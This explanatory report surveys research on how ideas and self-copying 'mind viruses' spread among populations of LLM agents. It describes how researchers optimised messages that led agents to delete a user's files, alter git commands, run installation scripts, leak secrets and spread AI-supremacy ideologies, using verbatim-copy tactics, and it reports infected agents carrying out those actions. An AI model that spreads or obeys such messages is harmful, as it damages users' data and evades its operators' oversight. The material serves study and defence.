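In the virus chain of Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea has to survive both a wipe and a retelling at every hop. In one experiment, the researchers let ideologies change freely over ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained material it was likely to pass on, even if little of the original ideology was left. They measured the ideology separately by asking the agents questions, such as how to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents, and having a judge model score the answers from 0 to 2.

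Some ideologies faded while the infection rate stayed the same. At first, one message about AI welfare included a request for agents to write down their position on AI rights. After the message had been passed on several times, that position had disappeared, but agents were still inviting each other to join a "Chain of Minds". In a message about American dominance, the claim that agents depended on American technology eventually became a claim that they depended on the processors and operating system of their own computer.

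The new agents' persona files caused part of this change. Each agent started with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which describes a helpful assistant, and when agents added an ideology to it, the two merged. In a late message from a chain about AI supremacy, an agent introduced itself as "resourceful and direct", qualities from the default file, and suggested writing monitoring scripts. It was waiting for humans to give it goals. Agents also retold the ideology in their own words, often in a form they found more acceptable.

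The way the researchers counted infections helps explain why the ideas kept spreading. The experiment tested for the request to tell others, so versions that lost this request dropped out, but a version could lose the ideology and stay in.

The researchers also tried the mind viruses they had developed for their coding team. Three of the six ideologies lasted ten hops, although nobody had designed them to survive a wipe. But the agents that carried them scored low on the ideology questions, and the scores tended to fall with each hop.

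Papadopoulos and colleagues then developed new versions on chains of two hops, keeping those that both spread and preserved the ideology. Many of these versions included instructions for each agent to send the text word for word and save it in a file. They compare these versions to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Some versions kept most of their ideology over ten hops, but many others that did well on two-hop chains lost it in longer ones.

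The mind viruses with instructions to carry out an action also included instructions to copy the text verbatim. Their infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The drop happened mainly because agents merged the text with the default persona file. To test how much of the wording survived, the researchers ran four of these viruses for 20 hops and wiped every file except SOUL.md between hops. They then measured what share of the six-word sequences in each surviving version came from the original.

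For two of the texts, most of the final versions were identical to the original. One text told agents to delete a user's files, and the other told them to alter the git commands that save changes to code. The other two texts accumulated changes despite the instruction to copy. Agents often kept only part of the text that told them to run an installation script. Versions of the cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one that stayed fairly close to the original and one that bore no resemblance to it. Some later versions of the advertisement included a note telling readers that they were free to change the text.

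### Exact copying

A computer can duplicate the text in an AI agent's context without error. People can photocopy a page, but they can't copy an idea in their heads that way. An emulated brain could copy files exactly, but its memories would be spread over the connections between simulated neurons, and there is no known way to copy a single idea from one brain to another.

An AI agent can copy a file with a command, or it can write the text out again word by word. A copy command works equally well at any length, but writing the text out becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. If an agent gets each word right 99.9% of the time, it reproduces a 500-word text without error 61% of the time, and a 2,000-word text only 14% of the time.

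Griffiths and Kalish's result does not apply to exact copying. If no message ever changes, the chain keeps its first message, whatever bias the agents share. The bias can still affect whether an agent agrees to copy the text, and what it changes if it decides to edit.

Agents often edit what they pass on because nobody has asked them for the exact words, and a request for the important parts invites a summary. They may also want to make an instruction more reasonable. In the 20-hop runs, one agent changed an order to act immediately into advice for agents that didn't yet have the relevant tool.

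Other text in an agent's context can also affect how it retells an idea. On the simulated social network, the researchers planted a post that asked new members to create a file, edit their SOUL.md and write a welcome of their own. One agent had also been reading the philosophical posts there, and it turned the request into a long reflection on consciousness and impermanence that mentioned the steps only in passing. No repost of this kind infected another agent.

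Even an exact copy can affect each reader differently. In the runs with the installation script, some agents saved the instructions but inspected the script before deciding whether to run it.

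## How ideas compete in a population of copies

An agent has limited room for ideas in its context and files, and limited time to pass them on. How common an idea becomes depends on how often it spreads to new agents compared with competing ideas, and on luck.

### The reproduction number

If each carrier of an idea meets *c* new agents, and the infection rate is *p*, each carrier produces on average

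*R* = *c* × *p*

new carriers. *R* is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. When it is above 1, each generation of carriers tends to be larger than the last. When it is below 1, the idea dies out.

In the virus chain of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the infection rate was 55% for ideas in the persona file and 17% for ideas in other files. *R*, the average number of new carriers each carrier produces, would be 1.1 for the persona file with two contacts per carrier, and 1.02 for other files with six. But the chain mixed both kinds of carrier, and 88% of later carriers used the persona file. The average infection rate was therefore about 50%, and with two contacts per carrier the idea would barely grow.

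Growth is fast once *R* is well above 1. If each carrier contacts five agents and each contact has a 55% chance of passing on the idea, *R* is 2.75, and a single carrier leads to about 25,000 new carriers in the tenth generation. This assumes a very large population. In a small one, growth soon slows because carriers meet agents that already have the idea.

Because *R* is an average, an idea with few carriers can die out by chance even when *R* is above 1. A carrier that meets two agents, with an infection rate of 55%, fails with both of them 20% of the time, and any carriers it produces run the same risk. Starting from one carrier, the idea has a 67% chance of eventually dying out. With five contacts per carrier, the chance is only 2%.

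The formula also treats every meeting as a separate trial, which may be wrong when an agent hears the same thing from several others. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) compares how strongly agents respond to one neighbour and to a group of neighbours who agree. The effect of the group was not the sum of the individual effects. Ranking populations of agents by their response to a single neighbour even gave the wrong order for their tendency to reach agreement. An infection rate measured in one-to-one meetings, as in the virus chain, could therefore be a poor predictor of how an idea spreads in a group conversation.

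### Small advantages

Suppose two versions of an idea have infection rates of 55% and 50%, and their carriers each meet the same number of new agents. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first version's carriers to the second's by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. After 10 rounds the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the more infectious version starts with 1 carrier in 100, it has the majority after 49 rounds.

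The number of contacts doesn't affect this ratio, but it can determine which versions survive. If each carrier meets 1.9 new agents on average, *R* is 1.05 for the better version and 0.95 for the other.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of selection in their 20-hop runs. They collected the surviving versions and tested them on new agents, 50 meetings at a time. Some infected more agents than the original text had. Successful versions had gained, for example, a line crediting the protocol to a named agent or a growing list of the agents that had passed it on. This is suggestive, but 50 meetings is a small sample. A measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the best score among several versions will usually be partly due to luck.

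### Random drift

One version can also take over by chance when none has any advantage, a process biologists call random drift. For example, 24 agents might each start with their own name for the same file. In every round, each agent adopts the name that a randomly chosen agent used in the round before. Names that no agent copies disappear for good, until only one is left. Each name starts with a 1 in 24 chance of being that one.

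Drift is slow in large populations. In this example, one name takes over after about 46 rounds on average. With 1,200 agents, it would take about 2,400 rounds.

Good ideas can also die out by chance while they are rare. If a new name appears among 1,200 agents and has no advantage, it has a 1 in 1,200 chance of eventually replacing the others. If it gains 10% more users per round than its rivals, its chance rises to about 18%, so it still disappears more than four times out of five.

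The neutral condition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows how much a population can change without selection. Each run had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, and lasted 25 rounds. In every round of the neutral condition, the experimenters replaced two random agents with new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of other randomly chosen agents' prompts. By the end, only 6.7 of the 20 original prompts had surviving descendants on average, and the most successful one was the ancestor of 32% of the population, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a sign that it was a better prompt.

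Selection had a much stronger effect. In another condition, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. On average, 93% of the final population descended from the leading original prompt. In 8 of the 10 runs, every final agent descended from it, which never happened in the neutral condition.

### The error threshold

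Spreading faster than its rivals does little for an idea if each new carrier gets a different version. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose a version gains *s* new carriers for every one a rival gains, but only a share *Q* of them, called its fidelity, receive it unchanged. The version can persist only if *sQ* is greater than 1, which means *Q* must exceed 1/*s*. If *s* is 1.5, *Q* must be above two-thirds.

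If altered versions never change back, the original's share of the population settles at

(*sQ* − 1)/(*s* − 1).

With an advantage of 1.5, that is 70% when fidelity is 90%, but only 10% when fidelity is 70%.

The threshold limits how long a text can be if every word matters. An agent that copies each word correctly 99.9% of the time can preserve a text of about 405 words if that text has an advantage of 1.5. Beyond that length, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them. If an idea survives rewording, its text can be much longer, because most changes to the words don't count as errors.

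Selection can also work against the copies' shared habits. In the testing rule example, where agents narrowed "Run all the tests" 10% of the time, the original rule's share settled at 17%. If notes with the original rule lead to 1.5 times as many new notes, its share settles at 72% instead. If they lead to only 1.1 times as many, just below the threshold of 1.11, its share settles at 32%.

### How conventions form

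Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, with each group running on a single model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

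With three of the four models, every copy in the group was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, whereas drift alone would have made every letter equally likely to win. Individual preferences explain part of the difference. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for instance, they strongly favoured "A" from their first move, and groups always settled on it.

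But groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. Choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they picked it 56.3% of the time, and experienced players then drew others towards it.

The preference came from how agents reacted after playing both M and Q. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, went back to Q in only 45%. The preference doesn't exist until an agent has a history, so testing a single agent with an empty context can't reveal it. All the agents had the same lopsided reaction, so its effects accumulated across the group.

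Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how group size affects the result. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, 98% and 100% in progressively larger ones.

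In a small group, either word can win through early luck before the shared bias has much effect, but in a large group luck averages out and the same word wins every time. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

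### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention was once every agent had adopted it. They added agents that always used the other letter and looked for the smallest minority of these that could convert the rest.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's chosen letter ranged from 2% to 67%. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent, and the highest came from Llama 2. Overturning the letter a model favoured took a larger share than overturning the less favoured one. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The paper reports a threshold of about 25% in comparable experiments with people.

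The researchers gave Llama 3 larger groups and a shorter memory than the other models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable across models. But within a single model, the letter the minority promotes clearly matters. A few stubborn agents can change a group's convention if the model is already biased toward the letter they promote.

### Following the majority

Players in the naming game learn about the group only through their partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent instead saw a list of everyone else's opinions. Each opinion was one of two meaningless letters, and half the group started with each. The software then picked one agent at a time to read the list and choose again.

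For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose a given opinion was close to

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *m* is the share of agents who hold that opinion minus the share who hold the other. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2 for the more popular opinion. If *β* is 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, which does nothing to increase its lead. If *β* is 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the lead grows. An idea's infection rate can therefore rise as the idea becomes more common.

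A lasting majority requires a *β* above 1. To reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, a group of *N* agents needs a *β* of roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, *β* fell as the list grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their limits are a poor guide to those of current models.

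*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) explains the limit as a failure of perception, in which agents become less sensitive to the balance of opinion as the list gets longer. That is plausible, but De Marzo and colleagues found that models did about equally well on simple counting tasks of different lengths, so agents may be able to count the majority in a long list and still be less inclined to follow it.

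These results seem to conflict with those of Flint and colleagues, whose larger groups were more predictable and almost always agreed. The results probably differ because of how much the agents see. A player in the naming game responds to its last five partners regardless of group size, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had to read a list that grew with the group.

### Norms of cooperation

Some norms, unlike the choice of a letter, require their followers to give something up. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies one such norm with a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the software pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. If everyone gives generously, everyone ends up richer, but any single agent can do better by keeping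 its units and accepting other agents' gifts. Donors can see how the recipient treated its last partner, so they can give less to agents that gave little.

After 12 rounds, the richest six agents continue to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40% and then match what others gave. A tenth-generation agent started at 62% and had detailed rules for responding to agents that gave too little.

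Letting donors punish recipients, by spending units to take away twice as many, widened the gap between the models. The option seemed to help the Claude groups, which hardly ever used it. The Gemini agents punished each other in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Luck also mattered. Two of the five Claude runs without punishment failed to develop cooperation. In those runs, first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but if the two researchers are right, a few chance decisions in the first generation determined the norm for all later generations.

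It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, the agents that survived were more generous than those that didn't, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Part of each trend may therefore come from how the model rewrites advice.

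### When agents select one another

In the donor game, the experimenters made survival depend on wealth. *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (Guttenberg and Rosa, 2021) made it depend on the agents' attention instead. The agents were 1,024 small neural networks on a grid, and each could receive messages from the 24 around it. The messages were short patterns with no meaning. At each step, a network picked one message from its memory and produced a new one, which could be similar or completely different.

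From time to time, the software copied a network into a neighbouring square, with small random changes to its weights. In the main version, it favoured networks whose messages others had picked most often. In other versions, it chose networks at random or left all the weights unchanged. Guttenberg and Rosa then counted the messages that had existed in more than 40 copies at some point.

| Starting weights | Networks the software copied | Common messages in each run |
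|---|---|---|
| Different | Those whose messages others picked | 43, 16, 21 |
| Different | Random ones | 1, 0 |
| Identical | Random ones | 0 |
| Different | None, weights fixed | 0 |
| Identical | None, weights fixed | 9 |

The networks could choose among messages in every version, but a large and growing variety of common messages appeared only when those choices affected which networks the software copied. When they did, the networks also became better at passing on messages over time. In one run 30 times as long, new messages appeared throughout, while some old ones remained common for 50,000 steps.

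The nine common messages among fixed, identical networks are the most relevant result for copies of a language model. If one such network tends to repeat a message, they all do, so the message can spread without any selection of networks. But the variety of messages soon stopped growing. Language models might well do better, since their contexts differ and they can write far more varied messages. The table has only one to three runs per version, so the exact counts mean little.

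Guttenberg and Rosa found that they had to keep the changes to the weights small, because at a much higher rate of change, drift in the networks prevented stable messages from forming. This resembles Eigen's threshold, except that the errors were in the agents rather than in the messages they copied.

### The shape of the network

The formula for *R* counts only contacts with agents that haven't yet heard the idea. In a ring where each agent can talk to two neighbours, one neighbour is the agent that passed on the idea. That leaves one new contact, so *R* can't exceed 1 however persuasive the idea is.

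A few well-connected agents can greatly increase *R*. Suppose 90 out of 100 agents have one link each and the other ten have 11, with the links placed at random. The average is still two links per agent. But the ten hubs have 110 of the 200 link ends, so an idea passed along a link reaches a hub 55% of the time, and each hub can pass it to ten more agents. That gives an average of 5.5 new contacts. At an infection rate of 55%, *R* is now about 3, and even at 17% it is 0.94.

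In the coding team of Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas spread poorly when they had to go through one agent to reach the rest. As an invented example, suppose an agent adopts the idea 80% of the time it hears it, but only a quarter of adopters pass it on. If the agent with the mind virus can message all five teammates, four of them adopt the idea on average, even if none of them passes it on. If it can message only one teammate, which can then message the other four, the average is about 1.4. An idea can therefore dominate one team and almost disappear in another, even when the agents are equally persuadable.

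The indirect route probably looked harder than it was because the researchers selected their prompts in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so an idea could score well without any teammate repeating it. Several mind viruses selected on two-hop chains later spread much further.

An idea that agents like but seldom repeat spreads much better on a message board or in a shared file than in private messages, because every agent can read it there without another agent passing it on.

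### Spreading well and being right

An idea's reproduction number depends on whether agents adopt it and pass it on, so it can be high even if the idea is neither true nor useful. Guttenberg and Rosa had some of their networks control a simulated two-legged walker and found that the messages neither helped nor hindered them at this task. The design made this result likely, however, because the networks had no way to include in their messages how well they had walked.

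In the simulated market, the ideas that spread made the agents worse at their job. Every agent had to solve arithmetic problems such as multiplying five-digit numbers. In the condition that charged for tokens, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit per token. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts that led to short answers therefore spread. But the model needed to write out its working to answer correctly, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds.

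Accuracy fell because it depended on length, which was expensive. No agent had decided to cut corners, since none knew about the payments or remembered earlier rounds, and the experimenters had not rewarded wrong answers.

In another condition, agents paid nothing for tokens but were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The way the model rewrote prompts may explain part of that rise, because accuracy also went from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, although that change wasn't statistically significant. The fines probably account for much of the rest. Correct methods spread in that market because someone checked the answers and removed the agents that kept getting them wrong.

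## Ideas fitted to the quirks of one mind

Whether an agent adopts an idea depends partly on how well the message suits its mind. People have subjects they care about and kinds of argument they find hard to resist. A message can also work for reasons unrelated to its content, as when Weckbecker and colleagues made a Qwen model more inclined to choose the lion by giving it 613 as a favourite number. The same message should work just as well on another copy of that model, though it might well fail on a different one.

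The same messages therefore tend to persuade all the copies or none of them. A message tuned to one copy may work on the whole population, unlike one tuned to a person's peculiarities, which is of little use on anyone else.

### A thousand different minds, or a thousand copies

Suppose a message persuades 10% of kinds of mind. If someone sends it to 1,000 minds, each of a different kind, about 100 will adopt it. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9, so the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

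If the message goes to 1,000 perfect copies instead, either all of them adopt it or none do. The average is still 100, because there is a 10% chance that the copies are susceptible, but the standard deviation is now 300.

Copying makes persuasion easier on average when someone can test messages before sending them. Without testing, it only makes the result less predictable. Suppose a tester tries 20 messages on a single copy, and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the tester has an 88% chance of finding a message that works, and that message will work on all 1,000 copies. A tester who tries the same 20 messages on one member of the mixed population is just as likely to find one that persuades that member, but it will persuade only about 100 of the others.

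Copies also make testing easier. A person who has heard 19 failed sales pitches will be wary of the twentieth, but a wiped or restarted copy hears every message as if it were the first. The messages themselves, however, are less likely to be independent. If one writer produces all 20, they will probably have much in common, which would put the chance of success below 88%.

The difference between the two populations is larger for an idea that has to spread from mind to mind. Suppose someone plants one carrier, and every carrier passes the message to five new minds. Among different minds, the reproduction number is 5 × 10%, or 0.5, so the idea dies out after about two minds on average have adopted it, including the first. Among perfect copies, the reproduction number is either 5 or 0, so there is a 10% chance that nearly all of them adopt the idea, which gives an average of about 100 carriers.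 Among different minds, the resistant ones protect the susceptible ones by not passing the message on.

Each time copies exchange an idea, they test it again on the same kind of mind, whether or not anyone intends a test. The versions that succeed most often become more common, so a population of copies will tend to accumulate ideas that suit its own quirks. In a mixed population, an idea has to appeal to several kinds of mind to keep spreading.

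### Why copies respond differently

Copies in actual use are less uniform, because their contexts differ and the software picks words at random.

Suppose that copies of a susceptible model adopt the message 55% of the time and copies of a resistant model 5% of the time. If 10% of models are susceptible, the overall average is still 10%. Out of 1,000 copies of one model, about 550 will adopt the message if the model is susceptible and about 50 if it is resistant. The standard deviation of the number of adopters falls from 300 to 150. A test on one copy also becomes less informative. If the message works, there is only a 55% chance that the model is susceptible. If it works on a second copy too, the chance rises to 93%.

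More generally, if *N* minds each adopt a message with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two minds' responses is *r*, the standard deviation of the number of adopters is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]).

Shared mistakes give a rough idea of how large *r* might be. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. Getting a forecast wrong is different from being open to persuasion, so the table uses these figures only as illustrations.

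| Correlation between minds | Standard deviation, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated minds) | 9 |
| 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.25 (the 55% and 5% example) | 150 |
| 0.40 (forecasting errors, different models) | 190 |
| 0.68 (forecasting errors, same model) | 247 |
| 1 (perfect copies) | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which an experimenter would hardly notice in a pair of agents, more than triples the spread in a population of this size.

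Context can also outweigh everything the copies share. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely the model was to accept it too. When instructed to be trusting and attentive to others, the model accepted even an implausible claim once a single peer had done so. It never accepted one when instructed to be sceptical and independent, no matter how many of its peers had.

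The source of the claim mattered too. With a more balanced persona, the model accepted a plausible claim after three experts endorsed it, but it needed more than nine endorsements from peers with a reputation for being unreliable. Existing beliefs also mattered, and the model needed much more support to accept a forecast of 22°C when the context had led it to expect a heat wave. A Mistral model gave similar results. But some of these personas directly told the model how far to trust other agents, so ordinary job descriptions probably make less difference.

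Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network, where some believed the claim from the start. For claims that were only just plausible enough to spread, most agents adopted the claim in some runs and few did in others, under identical conditions. An all-or-nothing result is weak evidence about how persuasive a message is to a single copy, because the agents were responding to each other and early luck could decide the outcome.

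Circumstances also mattered in the virus chain of Papadopoulos and colleagues, where even the best messages often failed to persuade agents. Agents with an empty persona file were more susceptible than agents with work to do. Work helped mainly by distracting carriers, which often forgot to pass the idea on when they found an unfinished project in their files. Agents were also more suspicious when the experimenters told them they were meeting other agents through a social network. A distinctive personality did not protect agents, and one with a pirate persona accepted the message in pirate slang.

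### Fitting messages to a model

Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted their mind viruses to particular models by repeatedly revising them and selecting among the versions, usually over nine to 14 rounds. Unlike genetic mutations, the revisions were informed by earlier results. Kimi K2.5, the model that made them, had access to the earlier versions' scores and, in the virus chain, to what the agents had said and done. The researchers chose Kimi K2.5 because Claude models refused to write mind viruses.

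A mediocre message could get a perfect score in a short test by luck, so a perfect score was weak evidence, as in the example where one success left the tester only 55% sure. The researchers therefore retested the apparent winners on longer chains with more agents, and counted a search as successful only if a message survived all five hops.

The researchers tried to develop a message that would get agents to reveal secrets. It had some success with Gemini 3 Flash, but no version spread among agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every attempt to fit harmful ideologies to Haiku 4.5 in the coding team also failed, so the researchers fitted those only to Gemini 3 Flash.

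### Which models and which ideas

In the coding team, the idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but it infected no agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. This might suggest that more capable models are generally harder to infect.

A model can reject a harmful ideology and still fall for a request to do something, as GPT-5.4 did. In the virus chain, where messages asked agents to carry out an action, it was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its persona file was empty. Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even the first Sonnet agent, which had the message in its own persona file, refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to infect.

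Comparisons between models are also uncertain because the researchers had fitted the messages to Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5. A low infection rate in another model could mean that it resists such ideas in general, or only that these messages didn't suit it. To check this for Sonnet 4.6, the researchers ran the whole search against it, with an empty persona file. They could hardly get even the first agent to accept a message. Harmless requests failed too, apparently because Sonnet 4.6 treats any self-spreading instruction as harmful. This is good evidence of real resistance, at least to messages that contain an open request to pass them on, since the search rarely produced subtler ones.

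Harmful ideas spread less than benign ones overall. A love of whales and concern for AI welfare caught on among Haiku 4.5 agents, while no harmful ideology did. But whether a harmful idea spreads probably depends on whether the agent recognises the harm. One message that spread among Haiku 4.5 agents led them to delete a user's files by making the deletion seem helpful. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection against harmful requests that seem helpful.

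*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested some newer models, with messages fitted separately to each. On average, the idea reached 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The set-up made exact copying easier than in the virus chain, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Finding a message for GPT-5.6 Luna took about 4,000 test jobs. The researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 because of the cost, and they warn that this doesn't prove the model is immune.

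Resistance of this kind increases the number of attempts needed to find a message that works, but doesn't change what a tester gains by finding one. The tester needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success if one message in ten works, and about 2,300 if one in a thousand does. In either case, the successful message may work on every copy of the model, and a popular model can have very many copies.

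### The viral persona

Many of the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed had the same odd style, whether they were about whales or American dominance. They were full of references to resonance, waves and echoes. They described agents as nodes in a network and included promises that something would persist after the next context wipe. Some also contained invented technical jargon or predictions of an inevitable unity. The researchers call this style the viral persona.

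It could have become common because it helps ideas spread, or because Kimi K2.5 writes that way whenever someone asks it for a mind virus. To find out which, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write two sets of new messages, one with the original instructions and one with more neutral instructions that left out details, such as context wipes, that might suggest the themes. Neither set went through selection. The researchers compared both with the messages that had done well after selection.

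| Theme | New messages, original instructions | New messages, neutral instructions | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| Inevitable unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

If a theme helped messages spread, selection should have made it more common. Most themes were about as common after selection as before it, and the prediction of unity became much rarer. The persona therefore seems to come largely from the model that wrote the messages. The instructions contributed too, since the theme of consciousness and persistence appeared in only about half of the messages when the instructions were worded neutrally. The comparison can't rule out that this theme helped messages spread,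 because 96% of the original messages already had it and selection could hardly have made it more common.

Qwen 3.5, GLM-5, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash used several of the same themes as Kimi K2.5 when the researchers asked them for mind viruses. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with protocols appearing in 27% of its messages and every other theme in 12% or fewer. Similar language appears in the "bliss attractor" of Claude 4 and in AI personas that human users have helped to spread. Nobody knows why so many models make this association. The models learned from much of the same text, including science fiction about machine minds, but that would not explain why Llama 3.3 differs.

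The researchers also tested whether the themes affect how well a message spreads. For the coding team, they had a model rewrite the messages without the themes. The originals had won a long competition, so almost any rewriting was likely to weaken them. As a control, the researchers therefore had the model also produce rewrites built around two of the themes. Both kinds of rewrite spread less well than the originals among Gemini 3 Flash agents. The versions without the themes usually spread less well than the controls, especially when the idea was harmful.

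In the virus chain, removing the themes had mixed effects. Harmful ideologies mostly spread less well, but the message about American dominance spread better. Some messages that the researchers developed from scratch while avoiding the themes also spread well. Removing the themes had no consistent effect on how well calls to action spread. The cryptocurrency advertisement spread far less among Gemini 3 Flash agents, while the message about the installation script spread more among Haiku 4.5 agents.

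In a further experiment with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, the researchers compared each model's internal activity when it had a themed message with its activity when it had a plain message promoting the same belief. They used the average difference as a steering vector for the viral persona. In both models, this vector resembled ones that earlier researchers had linked to melancholy and contemplation, and to characters such as an oracle or an echo.

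They then gave an agent a favourite subject and a tool for messaging other agents, and asked what it wanted to do. When they added the vector to the agent's internal activity, it contacted other agents much more often. When they added the vector at high strengths, Gemma's output became incoherent and the effect disappeared.

This suggests that the themes make a model more inclined to share whatever it believes. However, the themed messages may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, and the vector could have captured those appeals instead of the style. The experiment also measured only whether agents made contact, not whether they persuaded anyone.

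Together, the rewriting and steering experiments suggest that the themes have a modest causal effect. The themes may make a harmful idea more acceptable to models, or models may associate them with spreading. Either way, screening messages for talk of nodes and resonance will miss the ones that spread without it.

### Monocultures

Farmers have long dealt with shared susceptibility. Potatoes grow from pieces of tuber, so all the plants of one variety are clones. When potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, many of the rural poor depended on a single variety, the Lumper, which had little resistance to it. Mixed planting can also fail if the varieties share a weakness. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Farmers were growing many hybrids, but breeders had given most of them the same genetic factor for male sterility, which also made them vulnerable to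 the fungus.

Groups of agents that run on one model resemble the potato fields. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the failures this can cause "monoculture collapse". It describes single-model groups as the usual arrangement, because varied agents cost more to build and maintain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents with the same blind spots are also less able to correct a mistake that one passes to another.

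Models from different companies may share hidden weaknesses, so counting the companies in a system can overstate how diverse it is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The score is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together fool a chosen share of the models in a group, divided by the number of models. In the example of 1,000 perfect copies, one well-chosen message is enough, so the score is 0.001. If each message instead persuades an independent 10% of 1,000 different minds, persuading 90% of them takes about 22 messages, and the score is about 0.022.

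In one experiment, researchers took 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits and trained them further on labels from a single teacher model. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer distinct inputs to fool 85% of the group. Each program was still about as hard to fool individually, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have missed the change. The researchers also found lower scores for groups of language models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus than for the models those groups came from.

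These inputs have been slightly altered to cause a model to make a mistake, so they are only indirect evidence about ideas. But they suggest that training one model on another's output can pass on weaknesses as well as skills, even if the models otherwise have little in common.

### Shared resistance

Plants in a monoculture share their strengths too, so a fungus that can't infect one potato plant can't infect its clones. In the worked example, nine out of ten messages fail with all 1,000 copies. A thousand agents running on Sonnet 4.6 would probably have rejected every message that spread among Haiku 4.5 agents.

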